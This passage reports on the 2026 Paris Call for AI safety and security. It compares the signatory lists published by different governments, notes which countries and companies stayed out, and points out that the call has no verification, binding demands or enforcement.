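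Governments published different versions of the statement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch page lists nine of each. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to Canada's page, the statement is still open to new endorsements. The Dutch and French texts also name verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not. This matters because without verification nobody can tell whether a signer has kept its word.

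*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement is too weak. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, so the promises cover two of the companies with the most capable models, and probably a larger part of the danger than one would expect from the number of signers. But Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models, are listed neither as signers nor as non-signers.

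In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris Call lists a call for control of frontier AI models among the efforts it builds on, but makes neither demand binding. It also has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's fund or trade ban, so a developer that stays out loses neither funding nor customers.
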